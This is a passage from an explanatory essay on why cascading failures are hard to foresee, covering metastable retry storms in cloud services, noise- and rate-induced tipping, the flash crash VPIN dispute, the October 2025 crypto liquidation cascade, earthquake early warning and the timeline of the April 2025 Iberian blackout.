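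An operator can measure and lower the load on any day before a fault, but cannot control whether the fault lasts nine seconds or ten.

In October 2025, a failure in the database service DynamoDB disrupted Amazon's cloud. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), the database errors ended at 2:40 a.m., but the whole event lasted until 2:20 that afternoon. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* reports that problems with EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers, worsened after the database recovered and continued for about 12 hours. This looks metastable, although we cannot tell from the times alone whether a feedback loop was involved.

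### Finding the edge in advance

In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, a group of Amazon engineers and academics, tried to find vulnerable settings before a service fails. They modelled a server that can answer ten requests a second and normally receives five. Clients wait five seconds and retry up to five times. For every combination of queue length and pending retries, the model calculates how both are likely to change next. The server tends to return to an empty queue unless it passes a point at about 40 queued requests and 30 waiting to retry, after which it tends to get stuck.

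They checked this with a more detailed simulation in which the load tripled for ten minutes. A server with room for 35 requests in its queue recovered, but one with room for 150 never did, probably because a full queue of 35 clears in about three and a half seconds, within the clients' five-second limit. The longer queue, which an engineer might add as a safety measure, made the server more fragile. A test service on Amazon's infrastructure behaved much like the simulation, except that retries made up a 20 per cent larger share of requests after the surge.

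*Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) also examines which queue sizes, loads and retry rules make a retry storm possible. In *Modeling Metastability* (2025), Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues prove that a metastable state requires a feedback cycle in a simplified class of systems. An engineer who finds no cycle in such a system can therefore rule out a metastable state. A cycle alone isn't enough to cause one, since even an ordinary queue has a cycle. The paper also gives a procedure that checks every state a model can reach. In one of its models, a burst of eight requests passes harmlessly, but after a burst of ten the server stays busy with retries forever, even if no new requests arrive.

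A single number for the margin can still be wrong, because the formula leaves out the order in which a server handles requests. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, simulated a server running at 86 per cent of capacity with unlimited retries. A long enough surge caused permanent congestion, as one would expect from the formula. They argue, however, that a server at the same load can avoid this congestion if it handles new requests before retries.

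### What each method misses

In the retry example, the queue fluctuates in exactly the same way whether the software would retry twice or never, as long as no request times out. Statistical analysis of those fluctuations therefore cannot distinguish the fragile server from the safe one. Critical slowing down is a slower recovery from small disturbances, but the feedback from retries starts only after a large one.

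Direct measurement fails when nobody knows which loop to measure. Huang and colleagues describe a test at Twitter in which a surge lengthened the queue of a core service. The longer queue gave the program more memory to clean up, which slowed the work and lengthened the queue further. Even after operators had cut the load to more than 20 per cent below an earlier, healthy level, the share of successful requests kept falling, and only a restart ended the failure. An engineer who counted only retries would have missed this loop. Farahbakhsh and Lu's team describe a failure at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers oscillated because components that were each doing their own job of restoring stability disturbed one another.

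In the lake, by contrast, Carpenter and colleagues saw statistical warnings without knowing the precise mechanism of the shift. For a machine whose rules engineers can read, measuring the margin directly is usually more informative. The statistical signals are most useful where nobody can write the rules down, provided the record is long enough.

Both methods work best when fragility builds up slowly, however fast the later cascade is. Suppose the server with two retries starts at 30 requests a second and its load grows by 2 per cent a month. It crosses the safe limit of 33 after a little over five months, which leaves plenty of time for weekly checks, even though a surge can start the retry storm within four seconds. In the lake, the 28-day windows were short compared with the transition, which took three summers.

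Fragility can also appear suddenly. If a software update raises the number of retries from zero to two, the safe load drops from 100 requests a second to 33 as soon as the update is live. An engineer can calculate the drop before releasing the update, but statistical monitoring can't detect it in advance because no gradual decline precedes it.

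## Why is the trigger so hard to foresee?

An engineer who knows that a server is running above its safe load still cannot tell when a surge long enough to cause a collapse will arrive. When a system loses stability gradually, an observer can extrapolate its falling recovery rate to estimate when it will reach zero. That date is an unreliable forecast of collapse because a system can tip well before its recovery rate reaches zero, and some systems tip without any fall in the rate.

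### Shaking the bowl and moving the bowl

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip, which can be pictured with a marble in a bowl. In a gradual loss of stability, the bowl flattens until it no longer holds the marble. This is the case in which critical slowing down can give a warning. In noise-induced tipping, the bowl keeps its shape, but random shaking eventually throws the marble over the rim. In rate-induced tipping, the bowl slides across a table, and the marble goes over the rim if the bowl moves too fast for it to follow.

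A short calculation gives the speed limit. Suppose that a system's point of balance moves at speed r and that the system recovers at rate λ. The system trails behind by a distance r/λ, where the pull towards balance just matches the movement. If it tips once it is further than R from balance, it can keep up only while

r < λR.

With a recovery rate of 0.5 per hour and a limit R of 10 units, the highest safe speed is 5 units an hour. At 4 units an hour, the system trails by 8 units and keeps up indefinitely. At 6 units an hour, it would have to trail by 12, which is over the limit, so it tips. The recovery rate is 0.5 in both cases, so an observer monitoring it would see no difference.

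Ashwin and colleagues found an equally sharp limit in a simple climate model, in which ice reflects sunlight and so affects the average ocean surface temperature. They shifted the settings for this reflection, and a stable temperature existed throughout the shift. At a rate of 0.18 a year, the temperature strayed from balance and then returned, but at 0.19 a year it never returned.

Neither noise-induced nor rate-induced tipping requires a loss of stability, so Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect indicators of slow recovery to give useful predictions. They say similar methods may work for some systems that drift at a steady speed. People who control the speed of a change, such as a company deciding how quickly to move customers to a new service, may be able to avoid rate-induced tipping by adjusting it, but nobody can control the random shaking that causes noise-induced tipping.

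### How long a fragile system waits

The average wait for noise to tip a system follows a formula known as Kramers' law. If B is the height of the barrier the system has to cross and σ is the strength of the noise, then

mean wait ≈ C × e^(2B/σ²).

*A comparative study of stochastic resonance for a model with two pathways* (2018) gives the exponential part as the first approximation. The factor C is a time that depends on the curvature of the bowl at its bottom and at the lowest point of its rim. *Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews how mathematicians derived the law and when it holds. It holds only if the noise is weak compared with the barrier.

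Suppose that C is one hour and that 2B/σ² is 10. The mean wait is e¹⁰ hours, or about two and a half years. A small error in the noise strength changes this enormously:

| Strength of the noise | 2B/σ² | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent weaker | 12.3 | 26 years |
| as estimated | 10 | 2.5 years |
| 10 per cent stronger | 8.3 | 5 months |

Few people who monitor a bank or a lake know the strength of its disturbances to within 10 per cent. The mean wait also depends on the barrier, and lowering it by a tenth would cut the wait to 11 months.

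The noise that tips a system can also be much stronger than the external disturbances. *Phase Transitions Without Instability* (2025) analyses systems in which one variable temporarily amplifies disturbances in another before they die away. In a worked example, this amplification raises the escape rate from about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to 0.13 per unit of time. A system that would otherwise almost never tip then does so after about eight units of time on average, without losing stability first.

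Even someone who knew the mean waiting time exactly could not predict when a given system would tip. Under these conditions the waiting times follow an exponential distribution, which is memoryless, so a system that has lasted five years is no more likely to tip the next day than it was on the first. With a mean wait of two and a half years, one system in ten tips within about three months and one in ten lasts almost six years or longer.

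### Jumps in the ice record

Greenland's ice preserves evidence of what may be natural escapes of this kind. During the last ice age, the climate repeatedly jumped from a cold state to a warmer one. These jumps are called Dansgaard–Oeschger events. In *Tipping points*, Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) searched a detailed ice-core record for rising variance and autocorrelation before the jumps.

In their simulations, both indicators rose before a jump when the system slowly lost its stability, though the rise in autocorrelation was less clear. Neither rose when noise alone caused the jump. In the ice core, they found no event that was preceded by a significant rise in both indicators. Their paper gives the number of events as 17 in the text and 25 in a caption. They also cite earlier work in which the waiting times between events fitted an exponential distribution. They concluded that noise had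 caused the jumps and that nobody could have predicted one until it was about to happen.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen go further than their evidence when they exclude a gradual loss of stability. Their own simulations show that statistical uncertainty can easily hide a real rise in autocorrelation. A rapid change in some outside influence could also have caused a jump without warning, as in the climate model of Ashwin and colleagues. But none of these explanations would have let an observer at the time predict a usable date for the jump.

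Warnings are unreliable even where stability declines slowly. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, showed that common indicators can have high error rates even under favourable assumptions. An indicator based on a model of the particular system did better. Performance also varied between data sets, so they want researchers to publish the uncertainty with the warning.

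### A deadline without a date

People who cannot date a trigger can still work out how fast they need to be. The hazard rate h is the chance per unit of time that a trigger arrives while the system is fragile. If h is constant, the chance that no trigger arrives during a response of latency L is e^(−hL). The chance that the trigger comes first is therefore

1 − e^(−hL).

For noise-induced tipping, h is one divided by the mean wait. For other triggers, people have to estimate it from experience.

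| Latency of the response | Trigger comes first, at h = 5% a day | Trigger comes first, at h = 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.2% | less than 0.001% |
| 1 day | 4.9% | 0.01% |
| 30 days | 78% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | more than 99.9% | 2.5% |

At 5 per cent a day, an operator who can reduce the load within an hour will almost always finish in time, but a committee that needs 30 days will usually be too late. At 5 per cent a year, both will probably succeed, and the committee has time to consult widely.

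The formula also gives the longest acceptable latency, which for small risks is roughly the acceptable risk divided by h. Someone who will accept a 10 per cent chance of being too late has about two days if the hazard is 5 per cent a day, and about two years if it is 5 per cent a year.

A quick partial measure can reduce the risk during a slow repair. Suppose an operator spends an hour reducing the load, which lowers the hazard from 5 per cent a day to 0.5 per cent, and the permanent repair then takes 30 days. The chance that the trigger comes before the repair is complete falls from 78 per cent to 14 per cent.

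The weakest part of the calculation is h, the daily hazard of a trigger. At 5 per cent a day, the chance of a month without any trigger is 22 per cent, so one quiet month is poor evidence that the danger is small. It takes 60 days without a trigger to reject a hazard of 5 per cent a day with 95 per cent confidence. If fragility is growing, h grows with it and a constant rate understates the risk. The result is still useful when h is uncertain by a factor of two. The committee would be too late in 53 per cent of cases at 2.5 per cent a day and in 95 per cent at 10 per cent a day, while the operator would be too late in less than half a per cent of cases at either rate.

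### Did an indicator foresee the flash crash?

Some researchers have claimed they can do better than a hazard rate. On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, an event now known as the flash crash. In *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010) reported that their indicator, VPIN, had detected a growing danger in the hours and days before. López de Prado told Bloomberg that it could have predicted the crash two hours ahead.

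VPIN stands for "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading". Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell at posted prices, and they lose money to traders who know more than they do. Easley and his co-authors call such trading toxic. If it becomes too toxic, market makers may withdraw, and the remaining orders can then move the price a long way.

VPIN estimates toxicity from the imbalance between buying and selling. The calculation divides trading into buckets of equal volume. If buyers initiated 26,000 of a bucket's 40,000 contracts and sellers the other 14,000, the difference is 12,000, or 0.3 of the bucket. VPIN is the average of this fraction over recent buckets, usually the last 50. In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2012), its inventors suggested that regulators could slow or halt trading when VPIN signals trouble.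 They disclosed a patent application for VPIN and a financial interest in it.

In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko (2011) recalculated the indicator from every trade in the main futures contract on the S&P 500 share index between January 2008 and July 2010. Just before the crash, VPIN stood at 0.53. It had exceeded that level on 26 earlier days, or about once a month, so an alarm set there would have been false on each of those days. VPIN reached its record only after the crash. A later version of VPIN had exceeded its own pre-crash level on 49 earlier days.

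They also explain why VPIN soared during the crash. The original version counts all the trades in a minute as purchases if the price rose and as sales if it fell. When trading is so heavy that a single minute fills a whole bucket, the bucket appears completely one-sided, whatever the real mix of buyers and sellers, so VPIN rises simply because trading has increased. The later version uses the size of price changes to divide trades into purchases and sales, so a high reading partly reflects volatility that has already occurred. The VIX, an index of expected volatility derived from option prices, explained 21 per cent of the variation in the size of the next price move, compared with 2 per cent for the original VPIN and 11 per cent for the later version.

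Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, replied that the critics had attacked a method they did not advocate and conclusions they did not draw. They also argued that for more than an hour before the crash, VPIN had stayed above its 99 per cent level, which it exceeds only 1 per cent of the time. Andersen and Bondarenko (2013), in *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute*, could not reproduce this. In their calculation, the original version was at its 95.3 per cent level an hour before the crash, and it had stayed above that level for at least an hour on 39 earlier days. They also calculated that a proposed rule to halt trading whenever VPIN passed its 90 per cent level would have stopped the market on about one trading day in six if it used the later version.

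When Andersen and Bondarenko let buying and selling cancel out across buckets, they did find one suggestive sign, a marked increase in net selling about half an hour before the crash. They do not know whether this measure could predict a crash or only helps to explain one afterwards.

One crash is too few to settle whether an indicator works. *Evaluating VPIN as a trigger for single-stock circuit breakers* (Abad, Massot and Pascual, 2017) tested VPIN on 6,740 trading halts in 45 Spanish shares over 12 years. The exchange imposed these halts automatically after unusually large price moves. The periods that VPIN marked as toxic contained only 4.5 to 9.9 per cent of the halts, depending on how the researchers calculated it. VPIN is meant to detect only toxic trading, and some of the other halts may have had nothing to do with that. But the halts inside the marked periods didn't look much more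 toxic than the rest once the researchers allowed for earlier volatility.

The claim that VPIN predicted the flash crash therefore looks weak. Even if its readings had been exceptional, they would have been a fragility warning, showing that market makers might withdraw but not which order would drive them out.

### A trigger at 20:50

Cryptocurrency traders often use leverage, which means holding a position larger than the money they put up as collateral. With $10 of collateral behind a $100 position in Bitcoin, a 10 per cent fall in the price wipes out the collateral. The exchange sells the position before that point, in a forced sale called a liquidation. The sale pushes the price down towards the level at which the next trader's position is liquidated, so liquidations can cascade.

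Much of this fragility was visible before the crash of 10 October 2025, because exchanges continuously publish the total value of open positions. For perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price with no expiry date, CoinDesk's *The $19 Billion Liquidation That Shook Crypto* puts the total at $217 billion on 10 October and $123 billion the next day. A trader could have followed that total for months, but it is an imperfect gauge of fragility because it doesn't measure how little collateral backed the positions.

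The trigger was a social media post in which US President Donald Trump threatened China with 100 per cent tariffs. According to the timeline in Galaxy's *Crypto’s Most Violent Flash Crash Yet*, he made the threat at 20:50 UTC, and by 21:20 Bitcoin was about 10 per cent down on the day. Between 21:42 and 21:51, the token USDe, which is supposed to be worth a dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance, and forced sales there intensified.

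NewsBTC reports that Trump made a first tariff threat at 14:57 UTC, almost six hours before the post, so cautious traders had time to reduce their positions. But Bloomberg's *Trump Tariffs Upend Crypto Market, Trigger Record Liquidations* (2025) describes the tariffs as only the latest round, and a trader who sold at every threat would have sold often. One trader seemed to know when the post would come. Galaxy describes an account that built up a bet of about $400 million against Bitcoin and stopped adding to it one minute before the post. People with inside information may be able to predict when a trigger will come, but exchange managers can't rely on such information when they plan precautions.

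Published accounts differ on the size and speed of the liquidations. Blockworks, citing the data company Coinglass, reports more than $19 billion over about a day. Coinglass thought the true figure was probably much higher because of the way Binance reports liquidations. NewsBTC reports that $19.5 billion had been liquidated by 21:20 UTC, half an hour after the post. That is hard to reconcile with Datawallet's *October 10 (10/10) Explained*, which gives $6.9 billion for the busiest 40 minutes, or about 36 per cent of a $19 billion total. Datawallet also reports Binance's statement that about three-quarters of the day's liquidations came before Binance's price index for USDe went wrong. Binance has an interest in this account, which implies that the index error did not cause most of the damage.

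If Binance's figure is right, most of the liquidations probably happened within about an hour of the post. This fits newsletter writer Molly White's description of a crisis compressed into less than an hour. The published figures are not enough to show that most of the liquidations happened within 40 minutes.

On any of these accounts, a trader who needed five minutes to add collateral could still have acted after the post, but an exchange that needed weeks to tighten its leverage limits could not. The hazard formula gives the probability that a shock arrives during such a delay. If shocks of this size come twice a year on average, that probability is 15 per cent for an exchange that takes 30 days to tighten its limits and 86 per cent for one that takes a year.

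### Eight seconds for San Francisco

An onset alarm sounds after the cascade has begun, so it doesn't require predicting when the trigger will occur. But the eventual size of the cascade is still unknown, and earthquake early warning shows how long estimating it can take.

An earthquake starts at one point on a fault and grows as the break spreads. Sensors near the starting point detect it, and an alert can reach a distant city before the strong shaking, because the waves that usually carry the shaking travel at only about 3.5 kilometres a second. But small and large earthquakes begin in the same way, so *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) assumes that a warning system can observe an earthquake's growth but cannot predict its final size. The paper then calculates the longest possible warnings from an ideal system, which measures the earthquake perfectly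 and sends alerts without delay.

In a scenario that should favour early warning, a break starts on the San Andreas fault off the coast of northern California and runs south towards San Francisco, growing to magnitude 8. After 4 seconds the earthquake has reached magnitude 6, and the forecast for San Francisco is still close to no shaking at all. The warning time depends on how strong the forecast shaking must be before the city wants an alert:

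| Forecast shaking that prompts an alert, as a share of the acceleration of gravity | Time since the earthquake began | Warning time in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent (light) | about 20 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 5 per cent | about 38 seconds | 33 seconds |
| 10 per cent | about 54 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 20 per cent (very strong) | about 67 seconds | 8 seconds |

The city could have 48 seconds of warning if it acted on a forecast of light shaking, but only 8 if it waited until the forecast reached a damaging level. It has a reason to wait. Most earthquakes that look like this after 20 seconds stop before they reach San Francisco, and people there feel almost nothing.

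Real systems also take time to detect an earthquake and send the alert. Minson and colleagues give an example in which this takes 2 seconds and a person needs 3 seconds to take cover. That would leave 3 of the 8 seconds to spare, but a response that takes 10 seconds would not be finished in time.

Waiting doesn't always shorten the warning by much. *Exploring end-to-end earthquake early warning performance in large earthquakes* replays the magnitude 7.8 earthquake that struck Türkiye in February 2023, including a typical delivery delay. Very close to where the earthquake started, alerts for three different levels of shaking would have arrived at almost the same time, so people there would have gained little by choosing the most sensitive setting.

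Waiting for more data doesn't remove all the uncertainty either. Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) found in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that the strength of shaking varies so much that a warning system will make mistakes even with the correct size and location of the earthquake. It will fail to alert people who then feel damaging shaking more often than it will alert people who don't.

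By the flood economists' rule, users should act early if responding costs little compared with the loss it avoids. A train operator can slow the trains at the first sign of a large earthquake and speed them up again if the shaking stays light. Because a false alarm delays the trains by only a few minutes, the operator can act on a low probability and use most of the 48 seconds. Users for whom a false alarm is expensive have to wait for a higher probability, and in San Francisco they might get only eight seconds.

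## Can a control room act in time?

Control room operators act much more slowly than a relay but much faster than a regulator. On 28 April 2025, grid operators in Spain had several minutes to deal with one problem and solved it. Half an hour later, they had 27 seconds to deal with a different problem, and mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity.

According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, more than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate, which published its 472-page final report in March 2026. The panel's briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first ever caused by overvoltage.

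### Why voltage can run away

Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a grid. Spain's main lines have a nominal voltage of 400 kilovolts (kV). Voltage that is too high can damage equipment, so relays disconnect power plants when it rises above a set limit.

In an alternating-current grid, reactive power flows back and forth between devices without doing useful work. By convention, capacitors produce it and coils absorb it. Producing it raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A transmission line does both, as Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout*. The amount it produces is nearly constant, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the current. A lightly loaded line therefore raises the voltage.

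A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power when connected to the grid. It is either on or off, and in Spain operators switched it manually. Conventional power stations are more useful because they can adjust their reactive power continuously and automatically as the voltage changes, which engineers call dynamic voltage control. Bialek counts only ten conventional plants providing it that day, few of them in the south, although voltage has to be controlled locally and much of the wind and solar power came from the southwest.

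Spanish rules required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they delivered, regardless of the voltage. When their output fell, they absorbed less reactive power, and the voltage rose.

The voltage margin was also small. Most of Europe runs its 400 kV lines at no more than 420 kV, but Spain allowed 435. Power Magazine reports that Spanish generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the highest permitted voltage was at or just below the level at which plants could start to disconnect.

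### Half an hour of oscillations

From 12:03 to about 12:08, voltage and power in Spain and Portugal swung up and down about every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this oscillation to a converter, the electronics that connect a plant to the grid, and Bialek attributes it to faulty controls at a solar plant. A slower oscillation, with a swing every five seconds, lasted from 12:19 to 12:22 as generators in Iberia moved against those in eastern Europe.

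Large oscillations can make plants disconnect, so the Spanish operators followed a protocol they had agreed with the French operators. They reconnected lines to strengthen the network, reduced exports to France and changed the control mode of a direct-current link between the two countries. They also disconnected several shunt reactors, because the swings had pulled the voltage too low.

The Spanish government's committee of inquiry, Comité 28-A, recorded when the operators took these steps. It gave times to the minute, so the shortest intervals are approximate.

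| Operators' response | Prompted by | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the first shunt reactors | oscillation from 12:03 | about 1 minute |
| Reconnect five lines | oscillation from 12:03 | 4 to 5 minutes |
| Change the mode of the link with France | oscillation from 12:03 | 8 minutes |
| Connect five shunt reactors | rising voltage from 12:22 | 4 to 6 minutes |
| Start a thermal power station in the south | need for more voltage control | 90 minutes |

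Most of these responses were quick enough for oscillations that lasted three to five minutes and came 15 minutes apart, and the panel judged that they had worked. The power station was too slow. It was the fastest one available in the south, still hot after shutting down at 9:00, but the operators scheduled it for 14:00.

The same measures raised the voltage. The reconnected lines produced reactive power, the disconnected reactors no longer absorbed it, and lower exports left lines across Spain more lightly loaded. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that switching 11 lines helped damp both oscillations but made the overvoltage worse. Bialek puts the number at ten. The voltage was still within Spain's limits, so anyone monitoring those limits would have seen no violation.

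EPRI, a US research institute, judged the damping less favourably. Its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), written before the panel's final report, estimates the damping ratio, a measure of how quickly an oscillation dies away. Good practice is to keep it above 5 per cent. The estimates for four periods that morning were all 1 per cent or lower, including the one at 12:19, after the operators' first round of measures. EPRI concluded that the operators had treated the symptoms and left the cause in place. However, the estimates don't cover the minutes after the last measures, and the oscillations did stop. EPRI did this work for Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a stake in whether the grid operator or the generators are blamed.

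### Twenty-seven seconds

At 12:30 the voltage on the main network was between 410 and 420 kV and falling. At 12:32:00 it began to rise almost everywhere. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants running at a fixed power factor cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, calculate that this alone removed about 100 megavars of reactive power absorption. Smaller wind and solar units, including some on rooftops, also reduced their output or disconnected.

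At 12:32:57 a relay disconnected a transformer near Granada. The plants behind it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 megavars. Losing them raised the voltage further and brought other plants closer to their own limits, which created the feedback loop of the cascade.

| Time | Event | Seconds since the Granada trip |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW lost near Granada | 0 |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW lost near Badajoz | 19 |
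| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW lost across five provinces | 20 to 21 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 22 |
| 12:33:21 | the alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 24 |
| 12:33:24 | the direct-current link to France, the last connection, is lost | 27 |

Spain's nuclear safety regulator, CSN (2026), also puts the collapse at 12:33:24. Even a perfect alarm at the moment of the Granada trip would have left less than 27 seconds for a useful response. After the second large loss, only about three seconds remained before the two countries began to fall out of step with the rest of the continent. In practice, an operator would have needed to finish responding within the 19 seconds between the first loss and the second.

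Counting from the start of the voltage rise gives 84 seconds, which is why some accounts give a figure of a minute and a half. But early in the rise, it was hard to tell that it was dangerous. Comité 28-A reports that the voltage at the Olmedilla substation went from 413 to 428 kV in 57 seconds. Anyone extrapolating from that rate would have expected it to reach the 435 kV limit about 27 seconds later and might have thought there was still a little time, but by then the Granada transformer had already tripped.

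The voltage on the 400 kV side of that transformer was only 417.9 kV. The overvoltage was on the other side, in the network that collected power from the wind and solar plants. Transformers can correct this by changing their winding ratio, but EPRI notes that the automatic equipment typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before the first step, to avoid needless switching. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) points out that the voltage a plant's relay measures is often not the one the control room monitors. The operators therefore saw a larger margin than there really was.

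Even the official criteria for an overvoltage required a longer duration than this event had. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), a legal blog's copy of the panel's chapter on classification, shows that the voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds. The European scheme counts such an episode as a voltage violation only if it lasts more than 30 seconds.

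The times of the main events are well established, but the exact order of the smaller ones is not. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel's warning that many clocks were not synchronised accurately enough and that some trips may be missing from the list. Several plant owners had no fault recordings, so the panel could not find out why their units had disconnected.

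### The reactors that stayed off

At 12:32, operators had about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity connected. The other 42 per cent could have absorbed more reactive power, but the panel found that manual switching was too slow to connect it in time. Operators had disconnected some of those reactors during the oscillations.

The operators connected five of them between 12:26 and 12:28, and the voltage then fell for several minutes. At 12:31 they had no obvious reason to connect more, and connecting too many would have pulled the voltage too low if the oscillations had returned.

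According to Albustami and Taha, the final report concludes that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds and that only dynamic control could have limited the rise. Albustami and colleagues assume in their simulations that a manually switched reactor takes 30 seconds to respond. With that delay, an operator who started at the Granada trip would have finished at 12:33:27, three seconds after the last link was lost. An operator who started at 12:32:00, at the first sign of a rise, would have finished before the trip, but would have had no time to detect the rise or decide what to do.

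For comparison, Albustami and colleagues assume that an electronically controlled reactor responds in 150 milliseconds and a STATCOM, an electronic device that absorbs or produces reactive power, in 20. They tested such fast responses on simulated grids in 108 events that threatened at least one plant. Without a response, plants tripped 1,363 times in the runs with relay delays of 0.16 seconds and one second. With the calculated response, none tripped within the two seconds they examined. But if a relay acted within 20 milliseconds, even the fastest device was sometimes too late, and only a measure taken before the event could have protected the plant. The reserve needed was also sensitive to small errors in the voltage at the relay, and a real control room may not know that voltage.

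Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, argued in June 2025 that its reactors worked correctly. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), the company maintained that switched devices cannot make up for a lack of dynamic control by power plants. EPRI, working for power companies on the other side of the dispute, agreed that switching such devices by hand is ineffective against fast changes. This doesn't settle whether connecting more reactors earlier would have helped. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

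The panel recommended that grid operators switch shunt reactors automatically. Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026) describes the advice more cautiously, as a call for detailed analysis and, where appropriate, a common European approach. EPRI reports that the French grid operator RTE already has automatic switching on about half of its equipment of this type. In Sweden, 35 devices switched automatically in quick succession during a seven-second fault in 2022 and helped prevent a collapse.

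One automatic defence did operate in Spain and Portugal. Load shedding, which disconnects customers in stages when the grid's frequency falls, started at about 12:33:19. It was fast enough and worked as designed, but it was designed for a shortage of generation rather than high voltage. Disconnecting customers lightened the load on the lines and removed equipment that absorbed reactive power, which tended to raise a voltage that was already too high. Bialek lists load shedding among the steps that led to further trips.

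### What the operators could have done earlier

Operators had time to take several useful measures in the half hour before the cascade, and signs of trouble had appeared days earlier. On 22 April, six days before the blackout, the voltage in southwestern Spain rose by around 20 kV in less than two minutes and passed 440 kV at some points. Protective equipment disconnected some large users or plants, but the grid survived. Two days later the voltage fell by a similar amount just as quickly. On the morning of the blackout, large voltage swings began at about 10:30 and again disconnected customers.

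These were in effect fragility warnings, and they also show why people get used to such warnings. An operator who had seen the voltage recover on 22 April could reasonably expect it to recover again. EPRI describes how repeated violations without serious consequences can make operators less responsive to the next one.

The most direct preparation would have been to run more plants with dynamic voltage control. Red Eléctrica had chosen two generators for this in the southwest, but one became unavailable the night before and the company did not replace it. EPRI found that the number of large generators on voltage control that day was the lowest of 2025. On recordings supplied by Endesa, operators discuss the shortage in the south and mention the market's order of dispatch, under which cheaper plants run first, as an obstacle to running more of these plants. The recordings do not make clear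 whether the operators thought they were allowed to override that order.

The thermal station needed 90 minutes, and hydroelectric plants are often much quicker, so EPRI asks why nobody started them. It found no explanation in the published investigations. According to market data, some hydroelectric plants were available, and operators used many of the fast-starting units to restore power later that day. It is still uncertain whether they could have been running in the right places by 12:32.

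The operators' own switching made the situation harder to judge. They carried out more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage during the morning, including 17 reactor disconnections within one ten-minute period. The software that checks whether a grid could survive the next fault commonly runs every 5 to 15 minutes. If operators change the grid several times between two runs, the latest result is out of date. According to pv magazine, the operators also had no live display of the gap between the reactive power the system required and the amount generators were supplying.

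Albustami and Taha propose a tool to fill this gap. For each possible event, such as losing one plant or disconnecting one reactor, it calculates the voltage at every overvoltage relay and compares it with the relay's limit. It then looks for other plants that would trip in turn. In a simulated grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it identified the event that started the cascade. That would have been a fragility warning with a definite cause, and an operator could have responded by connecting a reactor or leaving a line disconnected. This result comes from a simulation, though, and the tool may be unable to determine whether a plant is safe if data on its relay or voltage are missing.

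### Who was at fault

In June 2025 Red Eléctrica blamed the generators, arguing that some had disconnected although the voltage was within the permitted range, and that others had not absorbed the reactive power the rules required. The panel's findings partly support this. Many protection settings differed from the requirements, and some conventional plants fell short of the standard for reactive power. But the panel also pointed to the manual reactors, the narrow voltage margin and rules that kept renewable plants from helping.

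After the final report came out, Red Eléctrica said that it "did not fail" and that the 49 experts had found no breach on its part that could have caused the blackout. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026) also reports its denial of wrongdoing. But the panel had said it did not intend to assign liability, so its silence about blame is weak evidence of the company's innocence. According to Bialek, Spain's competition regulator opened an inquiry in April 2026 into alleged "very serious" infringements by Red Eléctrica and "serious" ones by power companies.

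Spain has since changed the rule that kept renewable plants from helping to control voltage. Trade associations quoted by PV Tech reported that the new procedure was fully in place by 17 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout.

### Thirty minutes without operators

When engineers calculate whether a nuclear plant is safe, they commonly assume that operators take no action in the first 30 minutes after an accident begins. The crew may act sooner, but the plant has to remain safe if they don't. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation takes this approach in its *Safety Assessment Principles*, which call for safety systems to start automatically in fast faults, typically those that develop in less than 30 minutes.

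The delay gives the crew time to identify the fault before they need to act. Many alarms may sound at once, and acting hurriedly on a wrong diagnosis can do more damage than not acting. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators who misunderstood the water level in the cooling system cut back the emergency water supply within the first few minutes.

Thirty minutes is a planning rule, not a measurement of how fast crews respond. Some crews will diagnose a familiar fault in two minutes, and others will still have the wrong diagnosis after an hour.

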